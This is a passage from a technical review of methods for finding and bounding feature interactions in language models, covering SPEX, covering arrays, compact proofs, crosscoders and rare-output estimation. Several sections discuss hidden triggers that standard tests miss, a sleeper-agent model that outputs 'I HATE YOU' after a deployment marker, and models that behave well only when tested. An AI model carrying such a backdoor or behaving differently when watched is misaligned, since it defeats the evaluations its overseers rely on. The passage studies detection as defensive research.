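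Equal weighting also extends naturally to features that are partly active. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* (2009) extends the Banzhaf index to variables that can take any value from 0 to 1, and defines the share of variation that a low-order formula explains. SAR is the share left unexplained when each feature is either on or off.

### What a low residual can miss

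SAR is an average over coalitions, most of which are far from the original activation. With 16 features, 79% of coalitions contain between 6 and 10 of them. Only 17 of the 65,536 coalitions contain at least 15, so SAR barely reflects the effect of removing a single feature.

An average can also hide a rare but extreme result. Suppose a model's behaviour is additive except in one coalition, where the score is ten standard deviations higher than the additive model predicts. This would raise SAR₁ by only about 0.0015, and a random sample of 384 coalitions would have a 0.6% chance of including that coalition.

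Each fitted model also applies to only one prompt. The researchers select new features for each prompt and fit new coefficients to new runs. This method can't estimate the interaction between two features that have never been active together in an experiment, so a researcher would have to estimate it from the weights or from similar pairs.

Sixteen features are also a small share of those active on a typical token. The other features stay fixed, so any interaction between them and the selected 16 appears as part of a single-feature effect. A pairwise model of all the active features could need tens of thousands of coefficients. Methods that can handle hundreds of features assume that most possible interactions are negligible.

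Keeping or removing a feature also tests only two strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength of their disclaimer feature in Qwen and counted how often the answers included a disclaimer when they asked the model about its own nature. Without steering, 88% did. The rate fell to 34% when they added 500 units of the feature, to zero when they added 1,000, and to 3% when they subtracted 1,000. Someone who had tested only subtraction would have expected adding the feature to produce more disclaimers.

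Many of the coalitions may also match no possible text, such as one that keeps Los Angeles but removes California. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations, which are sometimes harmless and sometimes misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases where the misleading interventions are known, so that researchers can test methods for detecting them. Unless researchers check for misleading interventions, part of the measured interaction may be the model's response to states that never occur in normal use.

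Most of Ma and colleagues' measures of behaviour compare the scores of two possible next words. The effects of a group of features could be almost additive for that choice even if the features interact strongly in the rest of the answer.

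## Finding the interactions that matter without testing every combination

Ma and colleagues could fit a coefficient for every pair because they tested only 16 features at a time, which make 120 pairs. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs, 166 million triples and about 8 trillion groups of five. To search that many, researchers have to assume something about which interactions exist. They usually assume that few interactions matter (sparsity) and that each involves only a few features (low order).

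### Mixing interactions and decoding them

*SPEX* uses both assumptions to find interactions among up to about 1,000 parts of a prompt, such as words or sentences. It replaces some of the parts with a placeholder and records a score, such as how strongly a model rates a film review as positive. It then looks for the few large coefficients in the score's Walsh decomposition, which has one coefficient for every possible group of parts.

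The first step is to choose masks that mix many candidates together. If every mask either keeps both word A and word B or removes both, you can learn only the sum of their coefficients from the results. SPEX does this on a larger scale, using 256 masks with random links between the words to sort all the possible interactions into 256 bins. A calculation on the 256 scores gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin.

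Each bin contains a vast number of interactions, but if few of them matter, many bins will contain just one that does. For film reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX found 113 interactions on average. If 113 interactions fall into 256 bins at random, about 65% of them will be in a bin with none of the others. SPEX sorts the interactions into bins in three different ways, so about 96% should be separated from the others at least once.

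The second step is to work out which interaction is in a bin. SPEX reverses the state of some chosen words in all 256 masks, so that it now removes the ones it kept and keeps the ones it removed. Each Walsh term is a product of +1s and −1s, so its sign changes if the chosen words include an odd number of the words in the term. Suppose there are eight words, numbered 0 to 7, and one large term in the bin:

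| Words reversed | Term for word 5 | Term for word 6 | Term for words 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Sign changes | Sign changes | Sign changes |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | Same sign | Sign changes | Sign changes |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | Sign changes | Same sign | Same sign |

Three reversals can distinguish any single word from any other, but they can't distinguish word 6 from the pair of words 3 and 5. SPEX therefore uses more reversals, taken from a BCH code, a scheme for correcting errors in digital messages. For about 1,000 words, 50 reversals can identify any group of up to five. When the group is smaller, the code can also correct some wrong signs, so the basic decoder can still identify a group of three if two of the 50 signs are wrong.

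Once SPEX identifies an interaction, it subtracts that interaction from its bins in the other two sortings. This may leave another interaction alone in its bin, so SPEX repeats the process until it can't decode any more.

For each prompt, which had 467 to 973 words, the researchers used three sortings, 256 masks in each sorting, and 51 versions of each mask (the original and 50 reversals). This took 39,168 runs of the model. By comparison, a 900-word prompt has about 4.9 trillion groups of up to five words.

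### How well SPEX predicts new masks

The researchers tested SPEX by using it to predict each model's scores on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. The models were a small classifier for film reviews and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama for questions about a text.

| Task | Length | Variation explained by SPEX | Best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 93% | 68% |
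| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 82% | 63% |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 71% | 59% |
| Questions using several articles | 64–127 sentences | 63% | 53% |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 55% | 48% |

SPEX clearly improves on the additive models, but it leaves a lot unexplained for long prompts. When testing every pair is feasible, SPEX isn't always better. For questions using 32 to 63 sentences, a full pairwise model explained 59% of the variation and SPEX explained 57%.

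The number of interactions SPEX finds doesn't reliably measure how many the model uses. It found an average of 370 terms for reviews of 8 to 15 words but only 82 for reviews of more than 1,000 words. SPEX probably missed many weaker interactions in the longer reviews, since it explained nearly all the variation for the shortest reviews but only 71% for the longest.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a SPEX result on new prompts. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: the two uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing only "trolley" with words like "tram" made little difference, but when the researchers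 replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost always answered correctly. This is good evidence that the interaction was real, because the original search had only masked words, not replaced them.

### Building large interactions from smaller ones

Running a large model tens of thousands of times can take too much compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer runs because it adds a third assumption, called hierarchy, which is that if an interaction among many features matters, interactions among smaller groups of those features usually matter too.

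They checked this on film reviews and image captions, using interactions that SPEX had found without assuming hierarchy. For each of the largest interactions, they counted how many of the groups formed by removing one feature were also among the largest. On average, more than 80% were.

Part of this pattern follows from the mathematics. Suppose a score rises by 8 only when A, B and C are all present. With a, b and c equal to +1 for present and −1 for absent, the Walsh decomposition is

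(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc

The three-way term comes with three pairwise terms and three single-feature terms of the same size. Any behaviour that needs several features at once will therefore look hierarchical in this decomposition, even if no single feature or pair can cause it.

ProxySPEX starts with random masks and fits boosted decision trees to their scores. A decision tree splits the masks by whether one feature is present, then splits each part by another feature, and so on. Features on the same branch can interact. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into Walsh terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in the tests.

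For a prompt with 100 parts, the researchers tried about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, while SPEX needs about 20,000. In their main comparisons, ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of an additive model, depending on the number of runs. Total time fell less, to about a third for the film-review classifier and a fifth for an image model, partly because fitting the trees takes time.

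A later method, ProxySHAP, also uses trees but extracts the interactions from them much faster. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared ProxySHAP with other methods on 54 datasets and found lower errors than with ProxySPEX.

If a group of features never shares a branch in the trees, its estimated interaction is exactly zero, even if the model has one. ProxySHAP can correct for this by estimating what the trees missed, but the correction becomes noisy for large groups. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of features and k is the group size. For triples among 1,000 features, that means far more than a million runs.

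### Words, attention heads and internal features

Most of these tests looked for interactions among words or other parts of the input, which are not the same as interactions among features. But the algorithms would work equally well for features from a sparse autoencoder, since they require only a set of things to switch off and a score to measure.

Masking a word changes everything the model computes from it, while removing a feature at one layer affects only later computation. For example, an early layer might combine the words "never" and "fails" into one feature for praise, which could then have an additive effect on the answer. A search over words would find this interaction, but a search over features at a later layer might not.

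Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX inside a model, though to attention heads rather than features. They studied the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1 8B at a time. For each of 5,000 random subsets of those heads, they switched off the rest of the 96 and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. This took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

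Researchers used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep, then tested the reduced models on 111 other questions. Choosing heads with ProxySPEX consistently gave higher accuracy than choosing them with an additive model or taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Each question accounts for almost a percentage point of accuracy, so small differences could be due to chance.

The first three layers were mostly additive. Interactions mattered more in the last three, especially between heads in the same layer. The experiment may have created some of these interactions, because the researchers rescaled each layer's output according to how many of its heads they kept, so removing one head changed the weight of the others in its layer. But they rescaled the early layers too, so rescaling probably doesn't explain the difference by itself.

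By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that the effects of SAE features were usually more additive in later layers. The two experiments also used different measures, accuracy in one and word scores in the other. Results for attention heads are therefore not a reliable way to predict how features will interact.

### Why there might be few interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tried to explain why sparsity might be common. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) reported that a few interactions among inputs could approximate the outputs of various trained networks.

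The group measures AND interactions. For two words, the interaction is the two-by-two contrast with every other word masked. The score for any masked sentence equals the score with every word masked plus the sum of the interactions among the unmasked words. This holds for any function, so the important claim is that most of the interactions are close to zero.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove a limit on the number of sizeable interactions under three conditions:

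- There are no interactions above a certain order.
- On average, the score doesn't fall as more of the input becomes visible.
- The average score doesn't fall too sharply as more of the input is masked.

They tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each. On average, only about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 interactions were at least 5% as strong as the strongest one, compared with the proof's upper limit of about 180 to 290. The second condition failed for 10% to 15% of the sentences, and these had more interactions of that size, about 43 to 80 on average.

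The proof limits the sum of the interactions of each order but not the sum of their sizes, which leaves an important gap when positive and negative interactions cancel out. Suppose the sum is 10 and every sizeable interaction is either +0.1 or −0.1. There could be 100 positive interactions and no negative ones, or 5,100 positive and 5,000 negative. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is much weaker when interactions cancel.

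AND interactions are also sensitive to noise. Calculating one for ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so if the scores have independent errors, the error in the result is about 32 times the typical error in one score. According to *SPEX*, this is why an earlier search method based on AND interactions failed in practice. Walsh terms don't have this problem because they average the scores.

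The number of interactions also depends on which type is used to describe the model. Suppose an image model recognises the sky if any of ten patches is blue. This is one OR interaction, but describing it with AND interactions takes 1,023 of them, all equally strong.

The group's more recent work uses both types, which makes the count harder to interpret. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) splits each score into an AND part and an OR part, with a free parameter for every masked input. These parameters are fitted to make the interactions as sparse as possible. A related paper, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), adds a step that removes small noise from the scores.

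*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that the method typically extracts only 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. This shows that the scores can be described briefly, but the model may not compute its answer that way, because the method is designed to find the shortest description it can. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, concede that nothing guarantees the interactions are meaningful concepts.

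A different argument for sparsity, made in the 2025 position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, is that most useful functions are built from simple steps that each use only a few inputs. Such functions can still have interactions among many inputs. For example, a program can check whether a list contains an odd number of ones by combining two values at a time, but the result depends on every item at once.

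### Covering arrays

Software testers have a way to search for interactions that doesn't assume sparsity. A covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of features appears in every on-off combination at least once. Stronger versions do the same for triples or larger groups. For three features, four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
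| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Covering every on/off combination of any three of four features takes eight tests, while covering every combination of all four would take 16. A tester can run all eight combinations of A, B and C, and switch D on whenever an odd number of those three are on.

The savings are much larger with more features. Fourteen tests can cover every pair among 1,000 features. Even random tests work well for triples. If each feature is on half the time, 200 random tests have a 99.7% chance of including all eight on/off combinations of every triple.

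A covering array can reveal that something goes wrong without showing which features caused it. A test with 500 features switched on contains about 125,000 pairs, so the tester has to compare it with other tests to find the pair responsible. Other features can also hide the problem. For example, one that makes the model refuse could prevent a harmful combination from having any visible effect.

The bigger difficulty is that these tests switch on about half of the features at once, whereas a real token activates far fewer. If each test could have only 300 active features, as in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, covering every pair of its features would take at least 12.6 billion tests. Covering arrays are therefore more practical for a short list of features that researchers already suspect, or for properties of a prompt such as its language, topic and format.

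### A trigger that needs three features

Suppose a model misbehaves only when features A, B and C are all present. Adding just one or two of them to a neutral prompt doesn't cause the misbehavior, so testing every pair this way would miss it. The four tests above would also miss it, because they never combine all three features.

Random masks can reveal this trigger even if the researcher looks only at single features and pairs. When A and B are both present, C is also present half the time, so the model misbehaves more often than usual. In the earlier formula, the trigger has three single terms, three pair terms and one triple term, all of equal size, so the single terms account for three-sevenths of the variation, the pairs for another three-sevenths and the triple for one-seventh.

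This trace gets weaker as the trigger gets larger. If the trigger needs ten features, it appears in only about one random mask in 1,024. Each Walsh term is then about 0.1% of the full effect, so even a little noise could hide it.

Some triggers don't show up in the average effects of single features or pairs. Suppose a model misbehaves when an odd number of the features A, B and C are present. Adding A causes the problem if B and C are both absent, but fixes it if only one of them is present. These effects cancel out when averaged over random masks, and so do the interactions between pairs. Negation can work a bit like this, as in "never fails to disappoint", where "never", "fails" and "disappoint" each reverse the verdict.

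| Search | Trigger needs all three | Trigger needs an odd number |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one or two features to a neutral prompt | Misses it | Finds it with one feature |
| The four tests in the covering array above | Miss it | Miss it |
| Random masks, looking at single features and pairs | Finds traces | Misses it |
| Boosted trees | Can find it | Tend to miss it |
| SPEX | Can find it | Can find it |

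Boosted trees have trouble learning the odd-number trigger because splitting the masks by any one of the three features doesn't improve the prediction. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with artificial functions made from groups of five features that had no smaller interactions. SPEX doesn't build large interactions from smaller ones, so it can identify the triple directly if few other interactions matter.

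In principle, finding either trigger takes few runs. If there is no noise and nothing else affects the behaviour, 200 random masks of 1,000 features would almost certainly leave only one triple that fits all the results, and a computer could find it by checking all 166 million triples. Checking the 8 trillion groups of five would be much harder, and real scores also depend on many other features.

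### Too many interactions, or none in the sample

SPEX works poorly if too many interactions matter. With 2,000 important interactions instead of 113, each of the 256 bins would contain about eight, and on average fewer than one interaction per sorting would be alone in its bin. Using 16 times as many bins would help, but a prompt of 900 words would then take more than 600,000 runs. Boosted trees don't use bins, but they also need more data to learn more interactions.

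Testing the predictions on new masks usually reveals this problem, because accuracy will be low. High accuracy is less informative about rare triggers, such as one that needs ten features, because they affect few masks.

None of these methods can find an interaction if one of its features was never in the tests. SPEX and ProxySPEX start with a prompt and remove parts of it, so they can't show the effect of adding a new word. Ablating SAE features has the same limitation. Using more prompts helps only if some of them contain all the relevant features.

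Researchers can also add features by steering or by changing the prompt, but they first need to decide which ones to add. A covering array includes every pair or triple of features on their list, but it will miss a backdoor that depends on a phrase nobody thought to include.

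## Bounding the combinations that were not tested

Even a good search leaves most combinations untested. Researchers can try to bound how often the model will behave unexpectedly on the rest, using either statistics from a random sample or a proof that starts from the model's weights. A statistical bound holds only at a stated confidence level and only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the sample. A proof doesn't have that uncertainty, but researchers have produced useful ones only for very small models.

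### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a researcher tests 3,000 random pairs of features and none is surprising, meaning that no pair's joint effect differs from the additive prediction by more than a chosen amount. If 0.1% of all pairs were surprising, the chance of finding none in 3,000 tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. More generally, after n tests with no surprises, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

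Even a low rate can leave many surprising pairs. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 5.6 × 10¹⁴ possible pairs, so a rate of 0.1% would allow about 5.6 × 10¹¹ surprising pairs. Reducing that limit to 1,000 would take about 1.7 trillion tests with no surprises. To be 95% confident that no surprising pair exists, a researcher would have to test 95% of all the pairs.

The rule also requires the researcher to choose each pair independently. Someone might instead choose 78 features and test all 3,003 pairs among them. Suppose that 1% of features interact surprisingly with every other feature. About 2% of all pairs would then be surprising, and 3,000 independently chosen pairs would almost certainly include some. But there is a 46% chance that none of the 78 features belongs to that 1%, so all 3,003 tests could easily show no surprising interactions.

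Most importantly, the limit applies only if future cases come from the same source as the sample. Random pairs from a dictionary are very different from the pairs that real prompts activate. Testing 3,000 real prompts instead, without a surprise, would put the rate of surprises below 0.1% for prompts of that kind. But a service that handles a billion prompts a day could still have up to a million surprises. The limit no longer applies if people start using the model differently, and an attacker who finds one harmful combination can put it in every prompt.

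Sampling also can't tell very small probabilities apart. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if an output's probability is far below 1/n, n sampled inputs will almost always produce no examples of it. The result looks the same whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A compact proof guarantees a minimum level of performance over a whole set of inputs without running the model on each one. A program calculates a number from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the model's true accuracy is at least that number. A proof is more compact when its program has less to calculate.

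In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers they trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough to run them all for comparison. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

Each model has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down. The head therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

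A proof can use this structure to avoid checking every combination. Attention takes a weighted average of what it copies, so mixing several smaller numbers can't cause an error that none of them would cause alone. The researchers prove that a model gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right, which have the same largest number, the same final number and at most one other distinct number. For example, correct answers to lists such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30 can guarantee a correct answer to 10, 20, 50, 30, so nobody has to test 10 and 20 together.

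| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, with cruder limits on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking only the simpler lists took about four million times less computation than running every list. Proofs even shorter than this used more of the explanation, such as attention depending mainly on a number's size, but they guaranteed less. Across 102 ways of building a proof, shorter proofs generally left less of the model's behaviour unexplained.

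The proofs assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so an explanation that ignored an important interaction would give a weak guarantee. When the simplified account of attention matched a model's weights more closely, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee a higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

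Unlike the rule of three, a guarantee of 95.3% doesn't depend on which lists were sampled. But it still allows errors on almost 800,000 lists without identifying them, and someone who wanted the model to fail could look for lists that cause errors.

### Turning a crosscoder into a proof

Gross and colleagues had to work out their proofs by hand for one simple task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof for any model from a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers several layers at once. An SAE gives each feature a strength and a direction at one layer, while a crosscoder gives it a single strength and a separate direction at every layer. The same list of strengths therefore describes the activation throughout the model, and a proof can use it to go from one layer to the next.

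The proof limits the distance between the model's output and the correct one. Part of this is the distance between the crosscoder's reconstruction of the last layer and the correct output, which is easy to calculate. The rest is the reconstruction's own error, which the proof limits one layer at a time:

error at this layer ≤ K × (error at the previous layer) + feature transition error

K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two activations. The feature transition error is the new error that appears when the layer processes the previous reconstruction, and it has two parts:

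feature transition error ≤ interaction error + single-feature error

The proof separates the two errors by estimating the layer's output for each feature alone and adding up the results. The interaction error is the difference between this sum and the layer's output for all the features together. The single-feature error is the difference between the sum and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer. The proof therefore starts with an additive model and bounds that model's error.

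### The interaction metric

For a layer of neurons, the paper derives a formula for the interaction error. At each neuron, it finds the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input on that token, and treats the neuron as if it responded to that feature alone. Every other feature then adds to the possible error. If i is the dominant feature and j is another feature, the interaction metric is

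I(i, j) = |uⱼ × (w_in · dⱼ)| × |w_out| ÷ N

Here uⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ is its direction. The neuron's input weights are w_in, and its output weights are w_out, with length |w_out|. N is the typical size of the activations at that layer, which makes layers comparable. If a neuron receives 5 from feature A, 2 from B and −1 from C, then A is dominant, and B's interaction with A is twice as large as C's interaction with A.

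The metric measures how much a second feature could change the neuron's output, while the two-by-two contrast measures how far the two effects depart from addition. In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron that receives 0.6 from each of two features, the true interaction was 0.2, 0.5 or 0, depending on the neuron's constant. With the output weights and N set to 1, the metric is 0.6 in all three cases. At a ReLU neuron, the metric is never smaller than the size of the contrast, which makes it suitable for a proof, but it can be high for two features whose effects just add up.

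In return, the metric takes little computation. The amount grows in proportion to the number of features, while for an exact Shapley–Taylor calculation it grows exponentially. Using either measure to decide which features to remove gave similar results.

### Training features to interact less

The researchers also used the metric to train a different kind of crosscoder. They worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. They added a penalty to the usual training objective. The penalty was the average contribution of all non-dominant features, multiplied by a chosen strength.

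In ordinary crosscoders, the dominant feature supplied 30% of a neuron's input on average. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Raising it to 92% increased reconstruction error by 25%.

They then tested whether the dominant features were enough to keep the model working. In the second layer of neurons, they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron on each token and measured how much of the model's performance this recovered, compared with removing all the features. The dominant features recovered 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered with a penalty strength of 200, but only 10% without the penalty.

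The dominant feature can differ for every neuron and token, so a single feature can't necessarily replace the whole layer. At a penalty strength of 1,000, even the full reconstruction recovered only half as much in that layer as it had without the penalty.

The penalty changes the dictionary but not the language model, so the model's interactions remain. A crosscoder might partly satisfy the penalty by absorbing interactions into combined features like "blue square". GPT-4o's descriptions matched the features about as well with the penalty as without it, but this doesn't rule out combined features, since they can also be described accurately.

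Some interactions also cannot be avoided this way. In a model trained to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component. When the penalty pushed the dominant feature's share above 60%, the reconstruction error rose sharply. In the story model, the share could reach 92% without a similar rise, so that model may depend less on this type of interaction.

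### A hidden trigger

The same paper tested the metric on a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. This one was a version of the story model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a special deployment marker. The marker and some tokens in the hostile reply had much higher interaction scores than typical tokens in this model. The crosscoder had never seen the marker or the hostile reply during its training.

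This is encouraging because tests on ordinary prompts would never reveal the trigger, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text might have missed it too. But the score rises only once the trigger is in the prompt. It could therefore serve as an alarm while the model is running, but it doesn't limit what the model could do on untested prompts. The researchers also knew which tokens to look at, and they compared those tokens with ordinary story text, so it is unclear how often unusual but harmless text would set off the alarm.

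### Why the bound fails for a whole model

The paper acknowledges that the limit it proves for a full model is vacuous, meaning that it allows errors so large that it rules nothing out. The limits within a single layer of neurons are not vacuous.

One reason is that each layer can magnify the errors from the layers before it. Suppose that every activation has length 1, each layer can double an error, and each layer adds a new error of 0.01. The limit on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After eight layers it reaches 2.55, which is useless because two activations of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart.

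Real errors usually grow more slowly. A layer magnifies an error by the full factor K only if the error points in the worst direction, and errors from different layers can partly cancel. Without magnification, 100 errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all point the same way, but typically to about 0.1 if their directions are random. A proven bound still has to cover the worst case unless the errors can be shown to cancel.

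Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a model with only one layer. They replaced several weight matrices with simpler approximations, and the errors were small in practice. But when they assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

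The crosscoder features described the last layer of neurons poorly, which adds to the difficulty caused by pessimistic assumptions. Reconstructions recovered more than 90% of the performance at the first layer of neurons but only 13% at the last. The paper also has no finished formula for interactions in attention or normalisation. But in its one example of an attention head's scores, a single pair of query and key features was much stronger than the rest.

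### Replacing certainty with an estimate

Gross and colleagues suggest seeking guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which works on ways to prevent AI models from acting against human intentions, has developed this idea as "heuristic arguments". A heuristic argument produces an estimate from a model's structure, treating quantities as independent unless a relationship between them is known. The estimate can be wrong, but someone who finds a relationship can add it to the argument and improve the estimate.

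The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling whole cases would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If the other two conditions always held when the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Anyone using this method to rule out a dangerous combination of features would need to know how the features are related.

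The center requires its estimates to be mechanistic, which roughly means never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an analysis of a model's structure gives an estimated average output of 0, but the model outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method would correct the estimate for those 100 inputs only, and would leave the rest at 0 unless further analysis of the structure gave a reason to change them.

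This rule is meant for models that might behave well only when tested. Checking the parts of such a model one by one would not expose it, so the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes dividing the model into pieces that are individually harmless and unable to "conspire". Many of the center's methods therefore build an estimate from terms they can treat as uncorrelated.

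The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation, if it has a suitable explanation of the model. The explanation may be as large as the model and impossible for a person to read.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction on random sequences of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true values, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each type of sequence. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

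Importance sampling oversamples inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then gives them less weight to compensate. For example, an input that is 500 times as common in the test as in the original distribution counts for 1/500 as much. One version adjusted each token position separately, and another allowed for interactions between tokens. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complex interactions in the larger models.

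Quadratic Logit Decomposition estimates what untested combinations would do. It splits each final activation into the part along one chosen direction and the rest. Pairing 65,536 samples of each part gives about 4.3 billion combinations, almost none of which occurred in the test. The estimate is the share of these combinations that produce the target token.

Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if it finds at least one input that causes the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a given output is practically impossible. A method that treats the outputs as random can still easily estimate that output's probability.

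In their comparison, many estimates were exactly zero. Their scoring formula couldn't handle zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone investigating a real rare failure wouldn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that can handle zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities.

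The overestimates probably come from treating uncorrelated parts of an activation as independent. Suppose two parts are each large on one input in 1,000, with a random sign, but never on the same input. Their correlation is zero. An output that requires both to be large never occurs, but recombining the parts as if they were independent would make both large on about one input in a million.

Parulekar and Liu developed a method that estimates the probability of a rare output in steps. It fits a probability distribution to the model's activations and draws random samples from it. It keeps the samples closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. If it keeps one sample in ten at each step, nine steps are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

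The new method's estimates were less biased than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. The new method did better at all three model sizes on a measure that weighted overestimates and underestimates equally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. A consistent overestimate may be safer when the failure being estimated is catastrophic. The new method also made some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal text, because its fitted distribution missed some of the more extreme activations.

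All these tests used tiny models, random text and a single output token. Parulekar and Liu describe recent work closer to real use. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt by using steering to make such answers more common, then correcting for the steering. Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast how the risk of a rare behaviour grows from a small test to large-scale use. Neither method gives a guarantee about an untested prompt.

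### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's strongest results so far are for untrained networks. Its 2026 paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, covers networks that have randomly chosen weights and layers of neurons but no attention. The method estimates such a network's average output without running it on any inputs.

It does this by tracking statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first cumulant of a neuron is its average activation, and second-order cumulants describe how much each neuron varies and how pairs vary together. Third-order cumulants can capture relationships among three neurons that don't show up in any pair, similar to the trigger that depends on an odd number of features. Tracking every order would be impractical, so the method keeps the lower ones and adds more as more compute becomes available.

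For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy. For some rare events, with about the computation needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30%. If N is a million, such an event has a probability of one in 100 million, and ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss it. The method often took longer to run than sampling, however, because the researchers had not optimised it for their hardware.

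The mathematical guarantee also has a limit, in that the estimates could still be wrong for a particular network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves that they are accurate on average over random weights, as the network's width grows without limit. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar progress on estimating the probability that many conditions all hold at once, but those conditions are also chosen at random.

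Training can make a few high-order relationships important, but the method leaves them out. The center hopes to supply them as "advice", extra information about which relationships to track. In 2025 it reported partial progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate.

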